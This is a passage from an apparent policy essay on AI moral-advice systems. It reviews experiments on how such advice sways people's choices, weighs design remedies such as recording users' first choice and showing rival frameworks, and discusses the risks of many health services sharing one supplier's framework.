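Letting the user commit first is the easiest remedy to build in. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, had 358 people decide four dilemmas and then read a short piece of advice. When an AI's advice opposed their choice, they switched in 36 of 275 cases, or 13 per cent, so people can still change their minds after committing. The rate seems low next to the gaps in Krügel's experiment, but the study doesn't show how much protection committing gives, because the dilemmas were different and nobody in Wolff's study received the advice first.

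Wolff also reports that people who kept their choice still moved towards the advice on a sliding scale. However, participants used the scale only after the advice, so there was no earlier rating to compare. When the advice opposed the first choice, everyone who received utilitarian advice had, by design, first chosen duty. A difference between the two advice groups on the scale could therefore reflect where they started.

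Showing users rival answers has somewhat better support. In another of Wolff's studies, 361 people received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When both gave utilitarian advice in a dilemma about sacrificing someone, the odds of a utilitarian choice were about eight times as high as when both gave duty-based advice, though the true figure could be anywhere from two to 34. When the advisers disagreed, people followed each about half the time. Opposing advice therefore seems to cancel out, which favours designs that present conflicting answers from several ethical traditions.

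People tended to follow the adviser they found more helpful, who may have been the one who agreed with them, so they did not necessarily think harder.

None of these experiments tested whether disclosing the framework helps. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Telling people that advice came from an AI did little to reduce its influence, and Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning. A specific notice, such as "This ranking counts only years of healthy life", might work better than a general one, such as "this system may be biased", because the director would know what to correct for. Buyers should insist on disclosure anyway, so that people can object to the framework.

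Letting users set the weights is also untested here. It gives them more control over the result, but many will probably keep the defaults, in which case the supplier's framework determines the result. Those who change the weights may get back a more precise version of what they already thought. A designer can find out how common it is for users to keep the defaults by giving different users different defaults and comparing their final weights.

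For now, the most defensible combination is to record the user's first choice, then show at least two answers from openly named frameworks. This takes little effort, and even if it doesn't reduce steering, testers can use the record to see who changed their mind and in which direction.

### One supplier's framework in many organisations

Suppose 100 health services each face a choice like the clinic case, and half of them would screen patients without consent. If they all used a program that raised the chance of this choice by 10 percentage points, about 60 would do so. No single board could notice the effect, because its own decision would look like an ordinary judgement call. Someone would have to compare many boards, with and without the program, to see it.

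Lyu and colleagues warn that small shifts could add up as these systems spread, but their experiments, like the others here, studied individuals, so the concern about whole professions has not been tested directly. The argument for it is still fairly strong, because shared software makes mistakes harder to escape and to notice. When hospital boards decide separately, a patient who objects to one hospital's policy may find another that does things differently, and the hospitals can learn from comparing results. Both safeguards are lost if every board follows the same framework.

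A routine update to how a program words its requests to a language model could also change the moral advice every customer receives, even if the supplier had not decided to change the framework. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four language models everyday disputes, with no users involved, and varied how they asked for a verdict. When they changed only details such as where the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came first, the verdicts agreed in just 67.6 per cent of cases. Retelling a dispute from another point of view changed 24 per cent of verdicts, compared with about 8 per cent for trivial edits.

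Uniformity also has advantages. Patients with the same needs should not get different treatment because they live on different sides of a county border, and one program is easier to audit than 100 boards. As with advising systems in general, the case for uniformity is strongest where a public body has already set the rule.

Health services that share a supplier can protect themselves partly through the contract. They can require notice of any change that affects advice, and keep a set of test cases to run before and after each update. They can also insist on choosing their own frameworks, though this does little if everyone keeps the default. It would help more if a few services agreed to make some decisions without the program each year and publish the results, to give the others a comparison.
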